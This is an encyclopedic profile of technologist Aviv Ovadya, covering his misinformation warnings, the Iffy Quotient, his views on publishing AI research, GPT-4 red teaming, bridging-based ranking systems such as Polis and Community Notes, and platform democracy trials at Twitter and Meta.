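# Aviv Ovadya on deliberative democracy and bridging systems for AI governance

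## Warnings about misinformation and the misuse of AI, 2016 to 2024

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who works on how online platforms and artificial intelligence affect public debate, and on ways to give the public a say over both. He became known for warning, shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, that social media rewarded misinformation and had nothing in place to stop it. Since 2021 he has mostly argued that feeds should favour material that wins approval from people who usually disagree, and that technology companies should hand some of their most contested decisions to panels of ordinary people chosen by lottery. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Aviv Ovadya*, he has supported Meta and OpenAI in piloting such approaches.

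A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees, and in what order. In a representative deliberation, people chosen by lottery to mirror a population learn about an issue, discuss it, and then make a decision or recommendation. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of Ovadya's interest is in whose intentions the systems follow.

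Ovadya earned two computer science degrees at MIT, the second in 2010, and worked in the technology industry, including as an engineer at Quora. In 2016 he left that work to focus on misinformation. He then held a fellowship at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and in 2017–18 he was chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. He next founded the Thoughtful Technology Project, through which he did research and consulting, and later became affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He now runs the AI & Democracy Foundation.

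### The infocalypse

A few weeks before the 2016 election, Ovadya gave a talk called "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. He was concerned with the platforms' incentives more than with any particular lie. He argued that Facebook, Twitter and Google put clicks, shares and advertising ahead of the quality of information, so their systems favoured material that was often misleading, polarising or both. Employees of the big platforms largely ignored him. After the election, with Russian advertisements and Twitter bots in the news, the talk looked prescient. BuzzFeed News profiled him in February 2018 in *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), where he described the worse problems he expected next.

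Ovadya warned that machine learning was beginning to make it easy to fabricate convincing evidence of events that never happened, and he described several ways this could be misused. In "diplomacy manipulation", someone trains a system on hours of footage of a head of state and releases a fake clip of that leader declaring war. The clip needs only to be good enough to provoke a reckless response before anyone checks it. In "polity simulation", software floods legislators and regulators with letters and calls from constituents who do not exist, until officials can no longer tell which are real. In "automated laser phishing", a program uses people's public posts to write each target a fraudulent but plausible message that appears to come from a friend.

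Forgery and fake grassroots campaigns are old, and a skilled mimic could always impersonate a customer on the phone to a bank. Ovadya was concerned with how easy such tricks were becoming. He told Warzel that the situation changes "when anyone can do it because it's trivial". He reasoned that this ease would also produce "reality apathy", in which people stop reading their messages because every piece of spam looks like it came from someone they know, and stop following the news because any item might be fake. Democracy would then lose the informed public it needs, even if nobody believed the lies.

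Ovadya made the argument himself that spring in *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (2018). He wrote of an "infopocalypse" (the spelling varied), which he defined as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He called for large investments in monitoring the information people actually see; review boards, modeled on those in medicine, to assess the social effects of AI research and platform design; technical infrastructure to prove when and where a video was recorded; and changes to the rewards that platforms give.

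The word spread to other outlets. Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse* retold the profile for newspaper readers. BuzzFeed helped the film-maker Jordan Peele to make a fake video of Barack Obama as a public warning, and two years later it published *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020). Beebom pointed out that Ovadya's term had a precedent, since internet users had long joked about the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", meaning drug dealers, money launderers, paedophiles and terrorists.

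One sceptic, a blogger from the computer security industry, replied in *The information apocalypse* that anybody in the late 1990s could already fool huge numbers of people with a respectable-looking website and a chain email. The example was Bonsai Kitten, a hoax site with realistic pictures of kittens supposedly grown in jars. This is a fair objection to the idea that 2016 marked a break. It is a weaker objection to the claim about cost, because Bonsai Kitten was a single handmade hoax that sent everyone the same page, while laser phishing would produce a different one for each reader.

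### The Iffy Quotient and other remedies

Ovadya had already started on the first remedy on his list in late 2016, when he began building a dashboard to track attention to unreliable sources. At Michigan he turned it into the Iffy Quotient, a public measure of how much platforms amplify sites that often publish misinformation. Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist deliberately chose a silly name to acknowledge that the underlying judgments are fallible (*Iffy Quotient*, 2018).

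The calculation is simple. NewsWhip, a monitoring company, supplies the 5,000 links that got the most engagement each day on Facebook, and another 5,000 for Twitter. The team looks up each link's site in the ratings of NewsGuard, whose journalists award points for practices such as correcting errors and avoiding deceptive headlines. A site that scores below 60 is Iffy, unless it is satire, and a site at 60 or above is OK. If NewsGuard has not rated a site, the team falls back on a second rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, and if that fails too, the link drops out. The quotient is then

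Iffy / (Iffy + OK)

where each term has, since 2023, been the total engagement (likes, shares, comments and the like) with links of that kind. Before 2023 it was the number of links.

The result depends a good deal on the definition. Suppose that of 100 popular links, 10 come from Iffy sites, 60 from OK sites and 30 from unrated sites. The original 2018 formula kept the unrated links in the denominator and would give 10 per cent. The formula used since 2019 leaves them out and would give 10 in 70, about 14 per cent, for the same links. This is one reason Resnick said, in the launch announcement from the University of Michigan School of Information, that the trends were meaningful and the absolute number "not so much".

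The quotient has risen and fallen on both platforms, which does not look like a slide into an infocalypse. On Facebook it rose before the 2016 election, fell to 4.6 per cent by August 2019, went back above 20 per cent in the summer of 2021 and stayed under 5 per cent for most of the first half of 2023. On Twitter it reached nearly 30 per cent in November 2020, dropped to 5.4 per cent in March 2022 and was back at 22.6 per cent in January 2023. That last rise calls for some caution, because the share of popular Twitter links from unrated sites jumped from 33 per cent to over half in late 2022, while the quotient was climbing. Still, Resnick and colleagues argue that when two platforms face similar supply of and demand for low-quality content, a gap between them probably comes from their policies and technical features. This supports Ovadya's original diagnosis, that incentives matter and companies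 can change them, better than it supports his pessimism.

Site ratings are imprecise, since an unreliable site can publish a true story. Ovadya was also a founding member of the Credibility Coalition, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker page *Aviv Ovadya*. The group tried to assess individual articles using credibility signals that a reader or a program can check, such as whether the headline matches the text or whether the writer quotes outside experts.

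His idea of a "contextualization engine" goes further in the same direction. Much as a search engine takes a query and returns pages, it would take a post, a picture or a claim and return what a reader needs to judge it, such as where it came from and what others have established about it. The post would stay up, which avoids the need for a takedown, where someone has to rule on the truth and silence the loser. The closest thing in wide use is the community note, a user-written comment that X or Meta attaches to a post. Tech Policy Press' *The web needs a context layer built on a shared protocol* rates such notes the most promising tools of the kind.

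*It's the algorithm* provides evidence against relying on context alone. Researchers worked with a web search engine to gather nearly half a million observations of people whose results included links to misinformation sites. Ranking those links lower cut engagement with the sites by more than half, while giving users extra information had no statistically significant effect. People using a search engine may behave differently from people scrolling a feed, but the result suggests that a platform's choice of what to show matters more than the context it adds.

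### Publishing research that others could misuse

In 2019 Ovadya turned from notes and ratings, which deal with fakes already in circulation, to the laboratories that developed the tools for making them. OpenAI had at first declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2, for fear of making disinformation cheaper to produce. Machine learning researchers, who usually publish nearly everything, were arguing over whether the decision was prudent. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, tried to calm the argument by separating the issues involved. They did not recommend any one policy.

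"Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research," a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, begins by distinguishing three ways research can be dangerous. A product hazard is a finished program that anyone can run. A data hazard is code, data or a trained model that a person with some skill could turn into a weapon. An attention hazard draws attention to a harmful possibility, such as using cloned voices for fraud. Efforts to reduce harm can conflict. Silence reduces attention hazards, but without some public alarm, telephone companies have little reason to make it harder to fake a caller's number. Ovadya's own 2018 interviews were an attention hazard by this definition, and presumably he thought raising the alarm was worth the risk.

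Ovadya and Whittlestone next ask how a capability turns into harm, using voice cloning as their main example. Criminals have to know about it and believe that it will help them. They also need the skill to use it, or a product that makes skill unnecessary, and they can adopt it more easily if it fits into something they already do, such as telephone scams. Criminals will keep using it only if it is profitable. Each step is hard to reverse, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet". They use this idea to answer researchers who say that nobody has misused a technique yet, because misuse may be years away or may begin as soon as someone releases a free app.

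The voice-cloning example proved realistic. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls telling them to skip the primary. Robocalls were an old campaign method, but the voice was new, apparently an AI imitation of President Biden's, according to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted.

Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that a laboratory should decide what to release, when, and to whom, rather than simply whether to publish. It could publish a paper at once but withhold the trained model until detection tools exist, and then give it only to people it has vetted. It could release weaker versions first and watch what happens. It could also build in safeguards, such as watermarks or a requirement for consent from anyone whose voice is cloned. Most of these options come from fields with longer experience of managing danger, chiefly biosafety, computer security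 and the ethical review of research on human subjects.

Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge several difficulties with restricting publication. Two harmless papers can combine into a harmful one. Progress comes in such small steps that no single one looks like the place to stop. Some goals, such as convincing dialogue, are useful and dangerous for the same reason. If one laboratory holds back, another can publish and take the credit. Restriction also leaves a few groups in control of the technology. The case for it therefore depends on whether delay helps. Ovadya and Whittlestone think it can if society uses the time to build defences, but they offer no evidence on how well such practices have worked elsewhere and leave that question to others. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, which was published later in 2019 and cites their paper, was blunter, calling it "astounding" how unquestioningly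 researchers had gone on publishing advances in fake video. Ovadya later extended this concern to openly released AI models.

### Testing GPT-4 and violet teaming

Ovadya was one of the outside researchers OpenAI asked to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In this practice, called red teaming and taken from computer security, testers tried to get the model to explain how to build weapons of mass destruction or to produce antisemitic abuse, so that OpenAI could fix the problems they found. Ovadya told the radio programme Marketplace that the exercise was useful but too narrow, in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the model's safety document, that the red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation, and that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

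Ovadya objected that red teaming ends with a repair to the product, a limit that choosing better testers would not remove. A repair to GPT-4 does not help a school or a bank cope with a flood of machine-written text if the text comes from another model. In an essay for Wired that month, he proposed complementing red teaming with "violet teaming", which meant working out how an AI system could harm an institution or a public good, and then using the same system to build the defence.

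Ovadya used fraud as an example. A model that writes fluent, personal messages is very useful to swindlers, but it can also read such messages, and its ability to imitate a worried grandchild should help it notice when someone else is doing so. In the part of the interview that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) republished, Ovadya asked for tools that "take in all that text" and detect whether someone is using it for fraud or manipulation. He wanted AI companies to give the people building these tools early access and support for putting the tools to use.

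Whether this favours the defender is an open question. A scammer can run drafts past the same detector until one gets through, and a tool that screens everyone's messages has to read them all. The case for it is mostly that only the AI company can give defenders a head start. If both sides get a new model on the same day, attackers need only one good idea, while defenders have to build a product and persuade a bank to install it.

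### How the warnings have fared

In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that people could dismiss real recordings as fakes, and that allegations of a faked video had already been used to justify a coup in Gabon. By January 2024 politicians in several countries were dismissing real recordings this way. Donald Trump claimed that an advertisement showing his public gaffes was AI-generated, although the gaffes had been widely reported when they happened. In the article that the Press Herald reprinted, Ovadya said that politicians who see others escape criticism this way will copy them, which he called "a contagion effect." He added that platforms could watermark audio or adopt standards for tracing where media came from, but that the most important step was to stop promoting sensational and possibly false material.

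Three weeks before the US election, the Atlantic Council (2024) judged that few deepfakes had had the expected impact and that people treated most of them as memes. But ISD (2024), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined a random sample of 300 posts and found that users struggled to distinguish real from artificial media, and that platforms left debunked fakes up without labels. A sample of that size can show that users were confused, but not that the confusion changed votes. The most common use of deepfakes had little to do with elections. The Munich Security Conference put non-consensual sexual images of women at an estimated 90 per cent of the total.

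Polity simulation has come true in part. Warzel cited more than a million fake accounts that had already swamped a US regulator's public consultation on net neutrality. In *AI could still wreck presidential election*, Schneier (2024) recounts that in 2024 the US Justice Department acted against a Russian bot farm that used AI to impersonate Americans, and OpenAI disrupted an Iranian group that was writing fake comments with ChatGPT. Legislators can still hear from constituents, however. Voice fraud was under way by 2019, but people still use email. As for diplomacy manipulation, there is no well-known case of a fabricated clip provoking a military strike.

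The 2018 scenarios all depended on deceit, so they left out argument, which may be the more important capability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale immediately before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and researching them for about eight hours. The AI beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed its lead but did not close it. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

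In that study, the debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most of its advantage came from producing text cheaply and in quantity, which Ovadya had identified as the danger in 2018.

This does not show that chatbots can steer an electorate, because the participants had signed up for a conversation and most voters never do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found with 19,145 participants that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But that result also comes from survey experiments, where people have already agreed to give their attention, which a campaign has to win.

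Ovadya also wrote in 2018 that merely labelling something as forged would probably not be enough. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on a related question that supports his view. In a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether they were labelled as written by an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label.

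Reality apathy, the centre of Ovadya's warning, is the one prediction that nobody can check. He gave no threshold for it, and the Iffy Quotient doesn't provide one, because it measures what people engage with, not whether they have given up judging it. His projection also covered two decades, and more than half of that time remains. When Warzel asked which warning signs he was looking out for, Ovadya paused and said that he wasn't sure, and that a lot of them had already happened.

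## Bridging: ranking by approval across divides, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 Ovadya was spending less time on warnings and more on a different rule for choosing what people see. He still objected to the incentive he had criticised in 2016, by now known as engagement-based ranking, in which a feed orders posts by the clicks, likes, comments and shares each is likely to get. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) explains in psychological terms why this rewards division. People have good evolutionary reasons to notice a claim that an enemy threatens their family, so they react to it whether or not it is true. The ranking system counts the reaction and shows the post to more people. Politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs attention then learn to produce more posts like it.

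The last step matters most to Ovadya, who cares as much about what a feed leads people to make as what it leads them to read. When YouTube switched its main measure of success from views to watch time in 2012, creators had a reason to make longer videos. Because of such incentives, he thinks the two most popular reforms fall short. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often, and messaging services such as WhatsApp, which show messages in time order, have had many of the same problems in Kenya, India and Brazil. Letting users pick a ranking system from an outside supplier gives readers more control but does little to change what a politician gains by being outrageous.

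His alternative is bridging-based ranking, which favours items that show signs of increasing understanding and trust between opposing groups. It would rank an article about immigration that helps each side understand the other above one that enrages both. Ovadya acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much recommender systems currently divide people, but he assumed that the choice of ranking system makes some difference.

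In an invented example, a platform has 100 users, of whom 60 lean towards party A and 40 towards party B. Post X gets likes from 54 of the A users and 4 of the B users. Post Y gets likes from 30 A users and 24 B users. By total likes, X wins 58 to 54. If the platform instead multiplies the two groups' approval rates, X scores 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and Y scores 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so Y ranks first. Someone who wants to reach the top of this feed has to win over some of the other side.

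### The framework

Multiplication is only one way to reward approval from both sides. *Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, gives a general framework for comparing such methods. Attention is scarce, and the paper calls any system that directs it an attention allocator. An allocator fills slots with objects. In a feed, the slots are positions on the screen and the objects are posts. In a public meeting, the slots are stretches of time, the objects are the things people say, and the facilitator is the allocator. In each case, the allocator predicts the effects of each choice, combines the predictions into a judgement of value, and picks the best choice.

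To favour bridging, the allocator needs a representation of who is divided from whom, which Ovadya and Thorburn call a relation model. It consists of people, items, and the relations between them, such as a like or a disagree vote. One kind is a network of who follows whom. Another represents people as points in a space, with those who react alike close together. Large platforms already compute such positions to predict engagement, so they may have much of the necessary data.

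The allocator ranks individual items using numbers called signals. A platform could derive them from the wording of a post or from surveys. A common survey question is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The platform doesn't have to ask about every post, because it can train a model on a few answers and predict the rest. Signals can also come from patterns of interaction, and Ovadya and Thorburn discuss three.

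- Diverse approval means that people who usually disagree both approve of an item, as with post Y.
- Response bimodality looks at the spread of reactions. If ratings pile up at both extremes, in a U shape, the item is divisive, and a flatter or single-peaked spread counts as relatively bridging.
- Exposure diversity means that people see items from sources outside their usual circle.

Ovadya and Thorburn doubt the third pattern, exposure diversity. Several studies have failed to find the algorithmic "filter bubbles" it is supposed to burst, and other research suggests that indiscriminately showing people posts from the opposing camp can make relations worse. A platform could meet its target for exposure diversity while its users grew more hostile. Ovadya and Thorburn say the evidence for the other two patterns is also limited, but diverse approval at least requires some sign that people on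 the other side liked what they saw.

Metrics evaluate the whole system. A relation metric measures the state of relations at one moment, such as how many dehumanising posts the average user sees in a week. A bridging metric measures whether allocation is associated with relations improving or worsening over time. Metrics matter because a feed can score well on a signal without achieving the signal's purpose. Puppy videos, for example, win diverse approval, but a feed full of them would not improve political argument.

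### Polis and Community Notes

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, applied the idea years before Ovadya named it. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to two dimensions, so that people who vote alike appear close together, and then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide them into two to five groups without requiring anyone to declare a party.

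Polis then scores each statement by what Ovadya and Thorburn call group-aware consensus. For each group *g*, it estimates the probability that a member agrees, and multiplies the estimates together:

consensus = ∏ over groups of (agree votes in *g* + 1) / (all votes in *g* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. In the invented example, if every user without a like had voted against, these additions would change the scores to 0.11 for X and 0.30 for Y. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, points out that a single small group united against a statement can keep its score down even if all the other groups support it. With three groups, approval of 95, 95 and 10 per cent gives a score of about 0.09, while 75 per cent in each gives 0.42. This protects a minority from two large groups and gives it something close to a veto,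 provided that its members vote distinctively enough for the software to find them.

Community Notes on X works without groups. A note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful, according to X. The code that decides this is public. It counts a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and its core model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

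r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to raters in general. The last term accounts for viewpoint by multiplying the rater's position, fᵤ, by the note's slant, fₙ. The software estimates both on a single axis from the ratings alone, and their product is large when they match. Recommender systems commonly use this technique, called matrix factorisation, to predict what each person will like. Community Notes discards the personal part and uses iₙ. In the core model, a note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear, though X applies further checks.

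Suppose, to simplify, that raters sit at either +1 or −1 and that μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them. Everyone at +1 rates a partisan note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0. The equation fits if fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. If nine in ten of its raters came from the +1 side, its plain average would be 0.9, but its iₙ would still be 0.2. A second note with an average rating of 0.8 from each side has no slant and an iₙ of 0.5, and it appears. (The real software also penalises large values, which pulls these numbers down somewhat.)

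A single axis captures only the divide that best explains the ratings, which in the United States is likely the partisan one, and it can miss disagreements that cut across that divide.

### Taiwan and "generative" voting

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a public consultation process that the programmer Audrey Tang helped run before becoming the country's digital minister, used it to survey opinion on the arrival of the ride-hailing service UberX, according to the German project reframe[Tech]. Participedia reports that the developers designed Polis with the Iranian protests of 2009–10 and Occupy Wall Street in mind, and released its code in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government. Ovadya has mainly interpreted this work. Since 2022 he has cited Taiwan as a case of software finding views that bridge divides in policy-making, and he has then tried to define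 this kind of software.

*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) describes in general terms how such systems work (CI stands for collective intelligence). A collective response system takes a group of people and a prompt, such as "What is the most important challenge in education facing our city?" Participants write answers, then each evaluates a sample of the other answers, because there may be too many to read. The system then estimates how the whole group would judge each answer and reports the ones that best represent the group, for instance those with the most support across divides. Ovadya calls this "generative voting" because participants supply the options as well as the votes, whereas in an ordinary poll the people who write the questions decide the options.

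Ovadya notes in a footnote that Reddit's comment ranking has all the properties this definition requires, but fails most of his principles, which include helping participants understand each other and giving every answer a fair hearing. The United Nations came closer to meeting those principles in Libya, where it used Remesh, a similar commercial tool, to consult about a thousand people at a time.

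Ovadya acknowledges the main weakness of such systems, which is that a single round collects "gut opinions, not considered judgments". Repeating the process, with each new question building on the last answers, helps somewhat. For important decisions, he would use these systems to support, not replace, a citizens' assembly, where members have time, experts and moderators.

### What was new

YourView, an Australian site that operated before the 2013 federal election, gave participants more credibility when people who disagreed with them supported their comments. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen later showed that Facebook had experimented with ranking comments by whether they drew positive reactions from a diverse audience. Twitter was already testing Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, when Ovadya cited it as an early example of bridging in his 2022 paper.

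Ovadya contributed the name, the argument that these separate projects were doing the same thing, and, with Thorburn, a vocabulary for designing and criticising such projects. He also promoted the idea to people who run platforms and to the public, including in the Washington Post in January 2023. Later that year, he and Thorburn wrote in Nieman Lab that Facebook and X already used the core logic, though not in the main feed. In 2025 he contributed to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds report, which urged platforms to design recommender systems for users' long-term benefit instead of short-term engagement.

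Community Notes has spread furthest. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the company's version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which uses how contributors rate things as one sign of whether they hold different views.

### Evidence from notes and feeds

The evidence on the quality of notes is encouraging. Ovadya cited a peer-reviewed study of Birdwatch by Allen and colleagues, who found that ratings from enough users matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely. This finding is useful because the formula does not measure truth. It uses agreement between opponents as a stand-in for accuracy, which would work badly on a question where both sides are wrong.

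Coverage and speed are harder. By October 2024 users had written more than 1.28 million notes on over 738,000 posts and given more than 78.8 million ratings. That is an average of about 60 ratings a note, but most notes get few. A note that nobody on one side has rated can't be shown to bridge the divide. Researchers have compared posts that received notes with a weighted blend of similar posts that did not, and estimated that a note reduces later views, but it comes too late for people who saw the post while raters were still evaluating the note. New contributors also face some pressure to conform, since they earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome.

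Changing social media feeds could have a larger effect, but until recently the experiments were discouraging. Researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, removing reshared posts and showing less from like-minded sources, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts down people's X feeds for ten days. This narrowed the gap between users' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 2 points on the 100-point feeling thermometer.

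Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which an extension applied for up to six months. One alternative, a version of diverse approval that Thorburn helped to build, replaced political posts with others predicted to appeal to both parties. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican would find it, and did the same for the average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 on both scores.

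| Alternative ranking | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) | Change in time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | +0.48* |
| Add posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.51* |
| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | +0.19 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

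All five together reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small effect. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues equate this to reversing two and a half years of the long-run American trend, in which the gap grows by roughly 0.6 points a year. However, the thermometer result alone was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. There was no significant effect on empathy with the other party or on news knowledge.

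The result is disappointing for diverse approval, Ovadya's favourite signal, but does not refute it. The estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with no effect or with one as large as that of the two successful rankings. The team also tested a language model's guesses about what partisans would like, which it did not systematically validate, rather than actual partisans' approval.

All five also share a more basic limit. Only a few thousand readers had the extension, so nobody who wrote posts had any reason to write differently. Ovadya's main claim is that bridging would change what politicians and journalists find worthwhile to produce, and only a platform that changed the feed for everyone could test that. Stray and colleagues predict that the effects would be larger in that case, and they may be right.

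### Objections and replies

If posts are ranked by approval from all sides, the safest strategy is to post something that nobody could mind, and the field's stock example is the cat video. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this risk and suggest combining diverse approval with signals that reward depth. The 2024 experiment took a simpler approach and applied the test only when choosing among posts on political and social issues. Cat videos then gain no advantage, but a bland political post can still win.

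A post can also count as bridging because it appeals to a prejudice that some people on the left and the right share against the same minority. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that designers may need to constrain which bridges the system rewards. Someone then has to write those constraints, and the formula doesn't determine who. Polis partly protects a minority that forms its own cluster, but it doesn't protect one too small to do so.

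Other critics think some divides should not be bridged. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, attacked an early version of the proposal within weeks of its publication. Ovadya and Thorburn address the broader worry that bridging could "interfere with important processes that may be necessary for a democracy", and the argument that destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change. They answer that bridging means making conflict more productive, and does not require anyone to move to the centre or give up a cause. Ovadya adds that every ranking system, including a chronological one, favours some kinds of behaviour, so there is no neutral option. This is a good reply to people who want platforms not to intervene, but it is less useful to a movement whose message most people dislike at first. Such a movement would probably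 do badly in a system that ranks by diverse approval, however just its cause.

Fake accounts are a problem for any ranking system. Ovadya and Thorburn expect similar safeguards to apply to bridging, though they grant that it might bring new weaknesses. In the invented example, ten fake B users who like X and ignore Y would be enough to put X back on top. Under a ranking by total likes, only five fake accounts would be needed to lift Y above X. The ten would also have to behave like B supporters long enough for the system to class them as such, which takes extra work, but a determined government could do it.

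Companies worry more about losing engagement. Ovadya's 2022 paper gives them reasons to take the risk: advertisers prefer a calmer setting, regulators might apply less pressure, users might stay longer in the long run, and moderation would cost less if abuse were no longer rewarded. Meta was paying one contractor over $500 million a year for moderation. The 2024 experiment gives this case mixed support. Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time on X, but diverse approval cut it by half a minute, or roughly a sixth, from an average of about three minutes. Given that drop, a company would have little reason to choose Ovadya's version unless a regulator or its users pushed for it.

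Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of partisan violence. A platform that tracked only hostility would have called it a success. They recommend using many metrics, and Stray and colleagues measured support for violence and found no significant change. More metrics will reveal such a conflict, but someone still has to decide how much extra support for violence, if any, to accept in exchange for less hostility. Ovadya did not want companies to make that decision alone. In the 2022 paper, he proposed letting the people affected by feeds decide what those feeds should reward, through representative deliberation.

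## From platform democracy to democratic control of AI, 2021 to 2024

Ovadya wanted to take other decisions away from companies besides what a feed should reward. His general proposal circulated privately from 2020, and the Belfer Center published it in 2021 as *Towards Platform Democracy*. It starts from a dilemma over who sets the rules for online speech. A chief executive whom no user elected usually decides questions such as whether Facebook carries political advertisements or how YouTube weighs privacy against safety. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because politicians gain from rules that help keep them in power. Some constitutions also stop the state from regulating much speech. Ovadya adds that executives often don't want the responsibility either, since every option may anger someone who can retaliate.

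Ovadya proposes platform democracy, in which companies put their most contested policies to representative deliberations. He rejects two simpler solutions, user referendums and more settings for each user. Almost nobody voted when Facebook tried a referendum in 2009, and someone who uses settings to reduce the outrage in their own feed still lives among people who have not.

### How a representative deliberation works

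The organisers first hold a lottery in which everyone in the affected population has a roughly equal chance of selection. They pick between 40 and 800 people, depending on the design, and aim for a group that matches the population's demographics. They pay members and help with things like childcare, travel and internet access, because the group would not be representative if only people with free weekends took part.

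Members spend one to three weekends reading briefing materials, questioning experts, and hearing from the groups with a stake in the outcome, which for a platform would include the company. They then spend at least one more weekend in small groups with trained facilitators, where they draft and amend proposals before voting on them. The process often takes each member 40 hours or more. Panel members have the time and money to study the question, unlike busy voters in a referendum, who may go by instinct.

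The organisers broadcast the hearings and keep the small-group discussions private. Ovadya wants the wider public to watch people like themselves learn about the issue and perhaps reach an unexpected conclusion, and to send in their own opinions. He calls this "parascaling" and relies on it to make the decision legitimate to the millions who did not attend.

Ovadya's worked example is political advertising on Facebook in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg would give a fixed sum to an independent organisation, which would invite all American users, and possibly non-users, to enter a lottery for about 100 places. Before the participants met, Zuckerberg would commit Facebook to carry out any recommendation that won more than, say, 70 per cent of the vote, or to explain in detail why it was rejecting any that won more than 50 per cent, or both. Ovadya thought the process could take under three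 months.

The high threshold makes it unlikely that a proposal without majority support would pass by chance, an advantage Ovadya does not discuss. If half the population would support a proposal after the same preparation, the vote in a random panel of 100 would fall between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, and would almost never exceed 70. This calculation treats the members as independent, but they spend several weekends persuading each other, and one forceful member could move a whole panel. A cautious company could run several panels on the same question and compare the results.

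### The trials at Twitter and Meta

In Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy* (2022), Ovadya said that several major platforms were evaluating the approach, but he would not name them. One was Twitter, where he worked with the company to set up a pilot. The pilot stalled when Elon Musk bought the company later that year.

Meta went much further with its "Community Forums", which resemble Ovadya's proposal, though there is no good evidence that he designed or ran them. Meta and Stanford University name other organisers: the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Stanford's method, Deliberative Polling, dates from the 1990s. DemocracyNext's profile of Ovadya describes him as "formally or informally advising efforts at Meta, Twitter, and OpenAI", but doesn't specify how much he did at each. He also wrote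 about the largest forum for Wired, in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (2023).

Meta's first trial, early in 2022, brought together about 250 people from five countries in three online groups. Over two weekends they considered what Facebook should do about misleading posts on climate change, then voted on options the company supplied. According to BIT, the groups favoured the same top options and agreed that Meta should act. This gives some reassurance that forceful members did not sway the results, though three groups is a small sample. *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* (2022) reports that Meta would not tell Platformer what the groups had chosen, so the public could not check whether the company followed their advice.

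The next forum, in December 2022, was far larger. It asked how much responsibility companies such as Meta have for preventing bullying and harassment in virtual reality, particularly in members-only spaces, where users may expect privacy. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part over a weekend, in 19 languages according to Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*. (Stanford's announcement says 23.)

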